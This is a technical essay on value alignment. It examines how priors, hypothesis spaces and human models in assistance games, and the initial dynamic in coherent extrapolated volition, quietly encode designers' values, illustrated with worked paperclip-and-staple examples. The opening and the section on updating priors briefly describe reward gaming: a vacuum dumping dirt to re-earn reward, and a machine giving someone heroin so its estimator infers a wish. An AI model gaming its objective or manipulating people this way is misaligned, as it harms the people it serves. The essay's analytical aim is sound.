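# Who sets the values: reward priors in assistance games and the extrapolation dynamic in coherent extrapolated volition

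## Two designs that leave the goal to be found out

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to act on the goals that the people it works for actually have. Designers normally write a machine's goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes with numbers, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest score. People are bad at writing such rules. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

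Two proposals try to avoid the problem by never writing the goal down. One is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine serves a person whose reward function it has to infer. The other is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under CEV, the machine acts on the wishes people would share if they understood their situation better.

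Both designs have the same motive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. They close by answering Wiener with a proposal "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", and to design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) writes that he never thought he had the wisdom or authority to lay down Ten Commandments for an AI, and that he looked for ways to "refer the question back to humanity".

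Both designs still require someone to specify a good deal before the machine can start. How much must be specified, and who specifies it, is easiest to see in the assistance game because it has a formal definition.

### The assistance game

The game has two players, a human $H$ and a machine $R$ (for "robot"). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by a list of items. They don't say who fills in each one, but the answer is fairly clear for any machine that somebody builds.

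| Item | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | The designers, who decide what the machine's model represents |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to each player | The designers, within what people and hardware can do |
| $T$ | The transition rule: how probable each next state is, given the present state and both actions | The designers, as their model of how the world works |
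| $\Theta$ | The hypothesis space: every reward parameter $\theta$ that the machine treats as possible | The designers |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The shared reward for a state and a pair of actions, once $\theta$ is fixed | The designers write the formula; the person's $\theta$ completes it |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The initial distribution over starting states and reward parameters, which contains the prior | The designers |
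| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1: reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as reward now | The designers |

Play begins with a draw of a starting state and a reward parameter from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$ and the machine does not, though both know the prior. At each step both players see the current state and choose actions, each sees what the other did, and the transition rule produces the next state. Both collect the same reward, but the machine's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the machine never gets to read the score. The best pair of policies is the pair that maximises

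$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the discounted reward the two can expect together, averaged over the prior.

The machine shares the person's reward function but does not take on the person's appetites. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that watches someone make morning coffee should learn to have coffee ready for that person, not to drink coffee itself. The designers give the machine one fixed objective, to maximise this person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and leave the value of $\theta$ open.

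The value of $\theta$ can be as small as how much a person prefers paperclips to staples, or as large as a complete house plan. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game in the style of the block-building video game Minecraft, in which $\theta$ is the plan of a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. Working with a simulated human, their assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the human placed or broke a block from about 200 to 158. The goals came from a dataset of houses that the researchers chose. The 2016 paper's navigation experiment used a simpler prior, in which every weight between −1 and 1 was equally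 likely for each feature of the map.

The game draws $\theta$ from $P_0$, so the prior is correct by construction, and results about optimal play hold on average over that draw. But a real person's goals don't come from a distribution that an engineer wrote down. When designers use the game as a template for an actual machine, $P_0$ becomes a guess, possibly a bad one, about people's goals.

The definition also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ from the start and that it never changes. Hadfield-Menell said on Daniel Filan's AI X-risk Research Podcast that how realistic this is depends on what $\theta$ stands for. If it stands for something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a fixed $\theta$ is reasonable, but its connection to what people do may be incredibly complicated. If it stands for how someone feels from day to day, behaviour tracks it well enough, but it isn't fixed.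 Later work relaxes each assumption separately. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who has to find out by trial what they like, while the machine sees only the choices. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the preference may differ from one round to the next. In both, the designer still writes the set of possible preferences.

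### How the machine learns

The machine learns $\theta$ by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After seeing the human take action $a^H$ in state $s$, it computes

$$P(\theta \mid s, a^H) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\; \times\; P(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the human model. The human model is the assumed link from goals to behaviour, and it gives the probability of the observed action if $\theta$ were the person's true reward parameter. The machine computes this product for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation.

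Suppose a machine has to make someone a drink, and its prior gives coffee a probability of 0.8 and tea 0.2. In its human model, a tea drinker reaches for the kettle with probability 0.9, and a coffee drinker, who sometimes uses a filter, does so with probability 0.3. The person reaches for the kettle. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that action gives 0.24 for coffee and 0.18 for tea, which rescale to 0.57 and 0.43, so the machine still assigns coffee the higher probability. If the person reaches for the kettle again the next morning, the probability of tea rises to 0.69.

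The definition of an assistance game does not include a model of the human, because in theory the human's policy is part of the solution. In practice somebody has to supply a model, and Laidlaw and colleagues count this among the main reasons assistance games stayed so small for so long. A common choice is a "noisily rational" human, for whom the probability of an action rises exponentially with the reward it leads to under $\theta$, at a rate set by a single number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied that number in their navigation game, where the human was a program that chose its demonstrations in order to teach. The machine did best at a middling value, because it learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and when it assumes perfect behaviour, too many different reward parameters predict the same path.

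A cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows how much the machine's conclusions depend on its model of the human. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes bread and meat, or tomato soup, which takes bread, meat and tomatoes, and begins by preparing bread. Suppose the machine models the person as a cook who works as if alone. Both recipes need bread, so the machine cannot tell from this move which dish the person wants. Now suppose it models the person as a cook who knows the machine is watching and picks informative moves. Such a cook would have started with tomatoes if the dish were soup, so the machine concludes that it is a sandwich. The prior and the action are the same in both cases, but the machine reaches different beliefs about what the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the general point that what the machine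 can infer from an action depends on the whole policy it ascribes to the human, including what the human would have done under the other goals.

### Why the belief is enough

The machine's probabilities over $\Theta$ at a given moment are its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends on the history of play only through the current state and this belief (the human's policy also uses $\theta$). Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

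The proof relies on $\theta$ being the only private fact in an assistance game. In a general cooperative game with private information, each player must reason about what the other has seen, and the computation needed to play well grows very quickly. In an assistance game, we can introduce a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see and gives each of them an instruction before each step. The machine has no private information, so its instruction is just an action. The human's instruction is a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. The coordinator is then a single decision-maker who does not know $\theta$, and its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. An old result shows that the best choice in a POMDP depends only on the probabilities the decision-maker gives to the hidden states. The coordinator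 sees exactly what the machine sees, so it gives those states the same probabilities as the machine does.

One acknowledged limit of the theorem is that it assumes the two players can agree on a joint plan before the game begins, but nobody can program the human half. Hadfield-Menell adds in his thesis that one can construct games with several optimal pairs of policies, where the machine interprets the same human behaviour in exactly opposite ways from one pair to another. A person following one pair and a machine following another could then do very badly together.

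Even so, the result narrows the search for who sets the values. In such an optimal pair, a person can affect what the machine does by changing the state of the world or by shifting the machine's belief. Everything the machine learns about the person's goals comes through its belief, which depends on a hypothesis space, a prior and a human model. If two people with quite different goals leave the machine with the same belief in the same state, it acts the same way for both.

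### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky distinguishes what someone decides from what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. CEV applies the same idea to humankind as a whole and to much harder questions. The machine is to act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and to do so where those wishes agree.

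Nobody can read a person's volition directly, so it has to be computed by a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. The dynamic takes in facts about people, perhaps complete readouts of their brains, and returns an account of what they would want. Yudkowsky notes that calling a procedure volition-extrapolating does not make it so, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The programmers write the initial dynamic, which has to be roughly right because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." It does not have to be exactly right, because its main job is to find out what dynamic people would want in its place. The extrapolated volition may then rewrite or replace it, a step Yudkowsky calls renormalisation. His essay contains no equations for the dynamic, and he acknowledged that he might scrap the whole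 idea within a year.

### Goals that nobody wrote down as goals

A hidden value specification is a design choice that settles which goals the machine serves, though nobody presents it as a choice of goals. The priors in the assistance-game papers are hidden only in this sense, since anyone can read them. When a goal is written down openly, like the vacuum cleaner's reward for cleaning, anyone can see what it rewards and object. To object to a prior, one must first work out what the machine will do because of it. A rough test for a hidden value specification is to change the design choice, keep the people and their wishes the same, and see whether the machine ends up serving something else.

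The discount factor is a small example. It sets how much the future counts relative to the present, which people care about and disagree on. But it is not part of $\theta$, so the machine cannot learn how patient the person is unless the designers also build time preference into the reward function.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a starker case. A coin toss inside a sealed box decides which of two utility functions is the right one for an agent, and explosives then destroy the box. If the agent expects never to learn how the coin fell, it behaves as if it were certain of a single utility function, half of the first plus half of the second. The designer who set the odds at one half would have gotten the same behavior by writing that mixture into the code.

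That case is extreme because no evidence ever arrives. When evidence does arrive, the people served can contribute a great deal, and a designer may specify very little. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, observes that a simple program could in principle pick out a complicated goal if the right inputs supplied the complexity. He also thought that nobody yet knew how to write such a program for human values, and the dispute is about this gap between what is possible in principle and what anyone knows how to do.

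Proponents of both designs concede that the designers have some say. When Filan suggested that the choice of prior would heavily influence the analysis of an assistance game, Hadfield-Menell answered "Yes, absolutely." Yudkowsky writes of his own proposal that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They leave open how much of what the machine finally does comes from the people it serves and how much from the people who built it. If different reasonable priors, or different reasonable initial dynamics, all lead to the same final behavior, the designers' choice causes only some delay and some early mistakes. Otherwise, the designers have chosen among values, whether or not they meant to.

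## How the prior picks the machine's action

The best joint plan in an assistance game is the one with the highest expected reward under the prior, so each possible goal counts in proportion to its prior probability. A goal with a prior probability of 0.01 gets little weight, and a plan that serves it badly can still be optimal. The plan includes a response to everything the person might do, so the prior also governs how the machine learns.

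In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives a reason to judge a machine by its initial beliefs, even though it will soon have better ones. Suppose the designers build an estimator that applies a fixed rule to the person's behaviour, and they reward the machine according to the estimator's final beliefs. The machine can then score well by pushing the person into behaviour that the estimator interprets as a wish that is easy to satisfy. In Armstrong's example, a machine gives somebody heroin, the person asks for more, and the estimator infers that they love heroin. A machine that maximises expected reward under the prior gains nothing by doing this, because a consistent Bayesian cannot expect its own evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction chosen beforehand.

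Armstrong disagreed. If the human model treats asking for heroin as evidence of wanting it, the machine has no basis for classing the injection as cheating. He thinks almost the entire problem lies in the updating rule, and that a prior over preferences is of little use. He is right that a prior does nothing without a human model, but if the human model is held fixed, changing the prior can change what the machine does.

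### Acting on the mean reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the effect easy to calculate in a game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the machine take turns. In the deployment phase, the machine acts alone and learns nothing more about $\theta$. The machine's best policy in deployment is the one that would be best if the human's reward function were the mean of the machine's posterior.

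The theorem extends a result that Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove in a few lines. Fix a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$. The policy takes the machine through each state some expected number of times, with later visits discounted. Put those numbers in a list $w(s,\pi)$ and the rewards of the states in a list $R$. The value of the policy is the product $w(s,\pi) \cdot R$. The visits depend on the policy and the world, and are the same whichever reward function is the true one, so

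$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,\pi) \cdot R\right] = w(s,\pi) \cdot \mathbb{E}[R].$$

A policy's expected value under uncertainty about the reward equals its value under the mean reward, so the same policy is best in both cases. The machine can find the mean reward by plugging in the mean $\theta$ if the reward formula is linear in $\theta$; otherwise, it has to average the rewards themselves. This equivalence holds only once the machine has finished learning about the reward. While it can still watch or ask, the spread of its beliefs also matters, because information is more valuable when the machine is less sure.

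### Paperclips and staples

In the 2016 paper's example, a human and a machine make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. If the machine's mean estimate of $\theta$ is $m$, the expected values of these options are $90(1-m)$, $50$ and $90m$. The machine therefore makes staples when $m$ is below 4/9, paperclips when $m$ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

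In the paper's example, the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The machine knows this rule, so when it sees the human make one of each, it rules out every $\theta$ below 1/3 or above 2/3. The remaining values all predict the observation equally well, so the posterior keeps the prior's shape over that range. With the paper's uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.5, and the machine makes 50 of each.

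Now change only the prior. The Beta distributions are a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, each fixed by two numbers. Beta(1,5) has a density proportional to $(1-\theta)^4$ and leans towards people who like staples. Beta(5,1), with a density proportional to $\theta^4$, is its mirror image. For Beta(1,5), writing $u$ for $1-\theta$, the posterior mean after the human makes one of each is

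$$1 - \frac{\int_{1/3}^{2/3} u^5\,du}{\int_{1/3}^{2/3} u^4\,du} = 1 - \frac{35}{62} = \frac{27}{62} \approx 0.435,$$

which is just under 4/9.

| Prior over $\theta$ | Mean $\theta$ at the start | Mean $\theta$ after one of each | Machine makes | Worth to a person with $\theta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Beta(1,5) | 0.17 | 0.435 | 90 staples | 36 |
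| Beta(5,1) | 0.83 | 0.565 | 90 paperclips | 54 |

The machine has seen the same thing in all three rows. For a person with $\theta = 0.6$, the best outcome is 90 paperclips, worth 54. The prior that favours staples leads to an outcome worth 36 to them, a third less, and the uniform prior leads to one worth 50. The lopsided Beta(5,1) prior gives them the full 54, but it would give someone with $\theta = 0.4$ only 36.

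The prior has to be quite strong to change the machine's action. Beta(1,5) puts only about 1% probability on $\theta$ being 0.6 or more, so designers who chose it would have thought this person very unusual. With the slightly weaker Beta(1,4), the posterior mean is 0.449, and the machine goes back to making 50 of each.

The result also depends on the human's rule, which the paper introduced only as a supposition. In the best joint plan that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute for the game, the human makes one of each only if $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. That band falls between the machine's cut-offs of 4/9 and 5/9, so every prior over it leads to 50 of each. The person is in effect using the three moves as three orders, so someone with $\theta = 0.6$ would make two paperclips, and the machine would follow with 90 more.

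The prior matters only when the evidence leaves a range of $\theta$ that crosses one of the machine's cut-offs. A person who knows how the machine will interpret their behavior can sometimes prevent this. They need as many distinguishable signals as the machine has relevant actions. The person and the machine must also share an understanding of what the signals mean, and designers cannot program that understanding into people.

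### What an average hides

In deployment, the machine acts on the mean of its beliefs about $\theta$, so its uncertainty around that mean doesn't affect what it does. If it is certain that $\theta$ is 0.5, it makes 50 of each, and no other choice would have been better for the person. If it gives even odds to $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, it also makes 50 of each, but the person then gets a reward of 50 when they could have had 90, whichever value is true. Arbital's sealed coin toss has the same structure.

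Averaging also needs a common scale for different people's rewards, which the designers set when they write the reward formula. In the office-supplies game, the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1. Suppose $\theta$ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. The mean is 0.5, and the machine makes 50 of each. If the designers rewrite the formula so that a staple is always worth 1, a paperclip is worth 0.25 to the person who prefers staples and 4 to the person who prefers paperclips. Both people still rank all outcomes as before, and the odds are the same, but a paperclip is now worth 2.125 on average, and the machine makes 90 paperclips. The person who prefers paperclips has more weight in the average because the new scale makes their rewards larger. A prior over $\theta$ therefore doesn't determine the machine's behaviour until somebody also decides how to compare different possible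 people's rewards.

### Uniform over what?

A uniform prior will appeal to a designer who wants to leave the values to the person. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one for anybody who is "completely agnostic", with every reward between a minimum and a maximum equally likely. This follows the principle of indifference, named by John Maynard Keynes, which assigns alternatives equal probabilities if there is no known reason to favour one over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), defenders of the principle argue that any unequal assignment would represent knowledge one doesn't have. The principle seems right for a prize behind one of three doors.

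For a continuous quantity, though, the designer has to say in which units the probabilities are equal. Instead of $\theta$, take the exchange rate $r = \theta/(1-\theta)$, the number of staples the person would give up for one paperclip. It describes the same preference. Let the designer be uniform over $r$ from 0 to 10, and leave the reward formula as it was. The mean is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10} \frac{r}{1+r}\,dr = 1 - \frac{\ln 11}{10} \approx 0.76,$$

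and a machine that had to act before seeing anything would make 90 paperclips. With a uniform prior over $\theta$ it would make 50 of each. If the designer had been uniform over the reverse rate, paperclips per staple, the mean would be 0.24 and the machine would make 90 staples. All three designers could say that they favoured nothing. But everyone who prefers staples has an exchange rate below 1, which is a tenth of the range from 0 to 10, so the designer who is uniform over $r$ starts out 90% confident that the person prefers paperclips.

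In this case, one observation is enough to correct the machine's action. If the human makes one of each under the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, $r$ must lie between 1/2 and 2. The mean $\theta$ then falls to about 0.54, and the machine returns to making 50 of each. The human loses only through what the machine did before the observation, but not every bad prior is so easy to correct.

The end-points of the range matter too. If the designer caps the exchange rate at 2, the initial mean is 0.45 and the machine makes 50 of each; if the designer caps it at 1, the mean is 0.31 and the machine makes staples. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a learner has to reach a treasure room and can spend steps listening before it commits. The expert it learns from always walks straight there, so the demonstrations contain no information about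 how long to listen. The researchers supplied that information through a uniform prior over rewards, within limits of −100 and 10 that they call arbitrary, and varied the prior's mean. The learner's success rate and listening time varied with the mean, and its behaviour was optimal for each prior.

The general difficulty is Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on what is assumed to be equally likely. It is 1/3 if all angles at one end of the chord are equally likely, 1/2 if all distances from the centre are, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle.

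Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, sorts the possible replies to the paradox into two strategies. A defender of the principle can argue that Bertrand ran together several questions, each with its own answer, or that he asked a single question to which the principle gives one answer. Shackel claims to refute the first strategy and sees no reason to think the second can succeed. Neither strategy would help a designer much unless it also showed which description of a person's preferences to be indifferent over.

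A finite list doesn't fully avoid the problem. If the list is coffee and tea, a machine that gives each item equal probability gives tea one half. If the designer lists black tea and green tea separately, the total probability of tea rises to two thirds, though nobody has learned anything about the person.

### Invariance, Jeffreys priors and maximum entropy

Statisticians have long known about this problem and have proposed several repairs. The physicist E. T. Jaynes required that we assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same knowledge. For a designer who knows nothing about office supplies, swapping the words "paperclip" and "staple" leaves the problem unchanged, so the prior over $\theta$ should be symmetric around 1/2. Under the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, this symmetry is enough to determine the machine's action after each of the human's three moves.

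The symmetry depends on comparing one paperclip with one staple, but staples come in strips. A designer could just as well start by treating a paperclip and a strip of 50 staples symmetrically. A uniform prior over that comparison gives a mean $\theta$ of about 0.94 for single staples, so the machine begins by making paperclips. Shackel makes a related objection to Jaynes's treatment of Bertrand's chord problem, which he argues replaces the problem with a restricted version of it.

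Harold Jeffreys's rule removes the dependence on units by making the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change when the parameter changes a little. A designer who applies the rule to $\theta$ and another who applies it to the exchange rate end up with the same beliefs, which no uniform prior can guarantee. But applying the rule requires knowing how probable the data are under each $\theta$, and in an assistance game those probabilities come from the human model.

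A noisily rational person choosing between one paperclip and one staple picks the paperclip with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(2\theta-1)})$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The Jeffreys density is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For $\beta = 1$ it is nearly flat, and its value at either end is 89% of its value in the middle. For $\beta = 10$ it puts about 84% of the probability on values of $\theta$ between 0.3 and 0.7, where a uniform prior would put 40%. The rule favours values near the middle because a small change in $\theta$ alters the person's choices most there, not because the designers have evidence that people are nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples. For the human with sharp cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, the rule gives no usable prior, since a small change in $\theta$ almost never changes what that human does.

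The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes championed, tells the designer to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what they know, where spread is measured by $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With a finite list and no other knowledge, this is the uniform distribution again, so the principle doesn't settle whether to count tea once or twice. On a continuous range, the result depends on the units unless the designer supplies a reference distribution to measure spread against, and the designer must then justify that choice. For infinite lists of possibilities, the designer must add a constraint from outside, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory of which constraint to use when. An average from a survey would be a natural candidate, but by the mean-reward theorem, a machine that has to act at once acts on exactly that average. A designer who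 sets the mean $\theta$ at 0.4 has then chosen 90 staples, however spread out the distribution is.

More recently, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, try to be neutral about behaviour instead. They examine the prior that spreads probability evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1. Under this prior, the probability that a perfectly rational expert demonstrates a given policy is the share of the reward space in which that policy is optimal. These shares are generally unequal, so treating all rewards alike favours some behaviours over others. Lazzati and Metelli propose replacement priors that remove this bias for three common models of human behaviour.

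In the office-supplies game, a uniform prior over $\theta$ makes the human's three moves equally likely if the cut-offs are 1/3 and 2/3. If the human instead follows the best joint plan, they choose one of each with a probability of only 11%. To make the three moves equally likely again, the designer would have to put a third of the prior on the narrow band of $\theta$ values that lead to that choice. A prior built this way changes with the task and the human model, so a machine could start with different beliefs about the same person depending on where it first watched them. Such a prior is hard to defend as a claim about what people are likely to want, but it may be acceptable when the aim is to extend an expert's behaviour to a new setting with no other information, which is the problem Lazzati and Metelli address.

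### Planning without a prior

An algorithm that doesn't state a prior can still depend on one. Ng and Russell's 2000 method searches for a single reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir show that this is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates on rewards near zero. The equivalence holds when the expert acts optimally and the machine knows the expert's whole policy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has the machine increase the person's influence over what happens next, without estimating what they want. The proof that this serves the person assumes a uniform distribution over their possible rewards. For other distributions, the method needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want.

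Some critics of the principle of indifference would use a range of probabilities when they are completely ignorant. In the office-supplies game, after the human has made one of each item, this range could put the mean $\theta$ anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Each of the machine's three actions is best for some part of that range, so the machine needs another rule to choose among them.

One such rule, which Lazzati and Metelli discuss, finds the most that each action could fall short of the best one, then picks the action for which that amount is smallest. Making 50 of each can fall short by at most 10, while making 90 of either item can fall short by 30, so the machine makes 50 of each without anyone having to supply a prior. Lazzati and Metelli object that the rule can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also needs a bounded set of rewards, and it is unclear what bias the choice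 of set introduces. If the designers had left every $\theta$ above 1/2 out of the hypothesis space, the same rule would choose 90 staples, which could then fall short by at most 5, and the person with $\theta = 0.6$ would again get 36.

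## What the set of possible rewards leaves out

Leaving every $\theta$ above 1/2 out of the hypothesis space is a stronger step than giving those values a low prior. A goal with a prior probability of 0.01 can rise close to 1 if the evidence keeps favouring it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result, so a goal that starts at zero stays there however often the person demonstrates it, and the machine divides all its probability among the other goals.

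### Stationery that nobody wants

In a modified version of the office-supplies game, every item costs the human 1, and the human and the machine may each choose to make nothing. The designers don't know about the cost, so they keep the old formula. After the cost, a paperclip is worth $\theta - 1$ instead of $\theta$, and a staple is worth $-\theta$ instead of $1-\theta$. Neither is ever above zero, so making nothing is best for the human whatever their $\theta$.

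Under the designers' formula, 50 of each is worth 50 for every $\theta$, and making nothing is worth 0. The machine therefore never chooses to make nothing, whatever its prior or observations. If it has a turn every day, it makes another batch every day. If it knew that a person had $\theta = 0.5$ exactly, it would make 50 of each. For that person, this is the worst of the four actions, because it is really worth $50 - 100 = -50$, while 90 of either item would be worth $-45$.

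Suppose the person makes nothing, day after day, and the machine watches. If the human model has sharp cut-offs, every $\theta$ gives this behaviour a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule has no answer. If the model is a noisily rational human, choosing among nothing and the three pairs of items, the probability of making nothing is

$$P(\text{nothing} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta} + e^{2\beta\theta} + e^{2\beta(1-\theta)}}.$$

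A refusal is most likely at $\theta = 1/2$, because a person with a strong preference would have had more to gain by making their favourite item. The machine therefore treats each refusal as evidence that the person is indifferent between paperclips and staples. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior, after 100 refusals it assigns about 95% probability to $\theta$ being between 0.37 and 0.63.

A machine with the lopsided Beta(1,5) prior starts by making 90 staples. After 100 refusals, its mean estimate has risen from 0.17 to 0.47, and it switches to making 50 of each. The evidence has outweighed the prior, and a person with $\theta = 0.5$ now loses 50 per batch instead of 45.

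Now suppose the designers give a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that every item costs 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the machine already assigns probability 1 to $\theta = 0.5$. Someone who bears the cost makes nothing with probability 0.48, while someone who doesn't bear it makes nothing with probability 0.11. Each time the person refuses to make anything, the odds of the cost are therefore multiplied by about 4.4. After four refusals, the machine gives the cost a probability of 0.78 and stops making things. If the cost had started at one in a million, ten refusals would have been enough to make the machine stop.

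### How features and formulas exclude goals

Designers usually define $\Theta$ by choosing features rather than listing goals. Features are measurable quantities, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a table, and the reward is a sum of them weighted by $\theta$. Two situations with the same feature values get the same reward under every $\theta$, so $\Theta$ cannot represent the preferences of someone who cares about the difference between them.

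In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The possible rewards used three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close it kept to the table, and how far it kept from a laptop. Each feature's weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1. After removing combinations that differ only in scale, this leaves 19 possible reward functions. None of them penalizes carrying hot coffee past a person's chest, and none rewards moving the cup nearer the laptop, because the weights can't be negative. The researchers adopted that restriction to suit their features and planning software.

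Even a feature with the right name can have the wrong formula. The robot's table feature added up the distance to the table at every point along the path, so a perfect demonstration would lower the cup to table height immediately and keep it there. Most of the 12 participants lowered it gradually, as people normally do. The robot treated this as noise, and after one such demonstration, no hypothesis was clearly the most likely. It needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right one.

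The weighted sum $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$ excludes goals in which the value of one feature levels off or depends on another. It can't represent someone who needs 50 staples and has no use for the fifty-first, or someone who wants paperclips and staples only in matching numbers. Because the rewards add up over time, a kept promise can count only if the machine's description of the world records that somebody made it.

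Because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep $\theta$ fixed, no $\theta$ in $\Theta$ describes a person whose taste for coffee fades over the years, unless the state of the world includes whatever makes it fade. The reward function returns one real number, so it can rank any two outcomes, and a large enough gain always makes up for a loss. That leaves out people who can't rank two outcomes but don't consider them equally good. It also leaves out anyone who would refuse even the smallest risk of injury, no matter how many staples they got in return. If an injury lowers the reward by a finite amount, some risk of it is small enough to be worth taking for one staple.

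Each of these choices gives some possible people a prior probability of zero, and evidence cannot change that. The choices are therefore hidden specifications of values, though a designer would normally describe them as modelling.

### What a misspecified learner comes to believe

When the truth is outside the hypothesis space, the machine still has to put its probability somewhere. Let $P_0(a)$ be how often the person really takes action $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a parameter predicts that behaviour:

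$$D(\theta) = \sum_a P_0(a) \log \frac{P_0(a)}{P(a \mid \theta)}.$$

Compare two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. After $n$ independent observations, the logarithm of the odds between them is

$$\log\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(a_i \mid \theta_1)}{P(a_i \mid \theta_2)}.$$

The first term comes from the prior and never changes. The sum grows on average by $D(\theta_2) - D(\theta_1)$ with each observation. With enough data, the posterior favors the parameter with the smaller divergence, whatever nonzero odds the designers gave it at the start.

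Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the parameters the prior allows, and how the data really arise. When the model is correct, that set contains only the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that in models that no finite list of parameters can describe, the posterior concentrates near the parameters allowed by the prior that minimise the divergence from the true distribution.

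The person who refuses to make anything is a simple case. $P_0$ puts all its probability on "nothing", so $D(\theta) = -\log P(\text{nothing} \mid \theta)$, which is smallest at $\theta = 1/2$. As data accumulates, the machine becomes more certain of that value, much as it would if the model were correct, so a narrow posterior is no sign that the space contains the true reward. The divergence also measures only how well a parameter predicts behaviour, not how much the person loses when the machine acts on it. In this example, the best predictor leads to the action with the greatest loss for the person.

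Sometimes the belief never settles, as Berk also showed by example. Suppose $\Theta$ contains only 0.2 and 0.8, and the person is indifferent and picks a paperclip or a staple by tossing a coin. Both values predict the choices equally badly. With equal priors and a noisily rational human model with $\beta = 5$, the machine becomes more than 99% sure that $\theta$ is 0.8 once the person has picked two more paperclips than staples, and equally sure that it is 0.2 once the person has picked two more staples than paperclips. Over a long enough run of tosses, the lead switches repeatedly, and the machine keeps moving between near-certainty of one value and near-certainty of the other.

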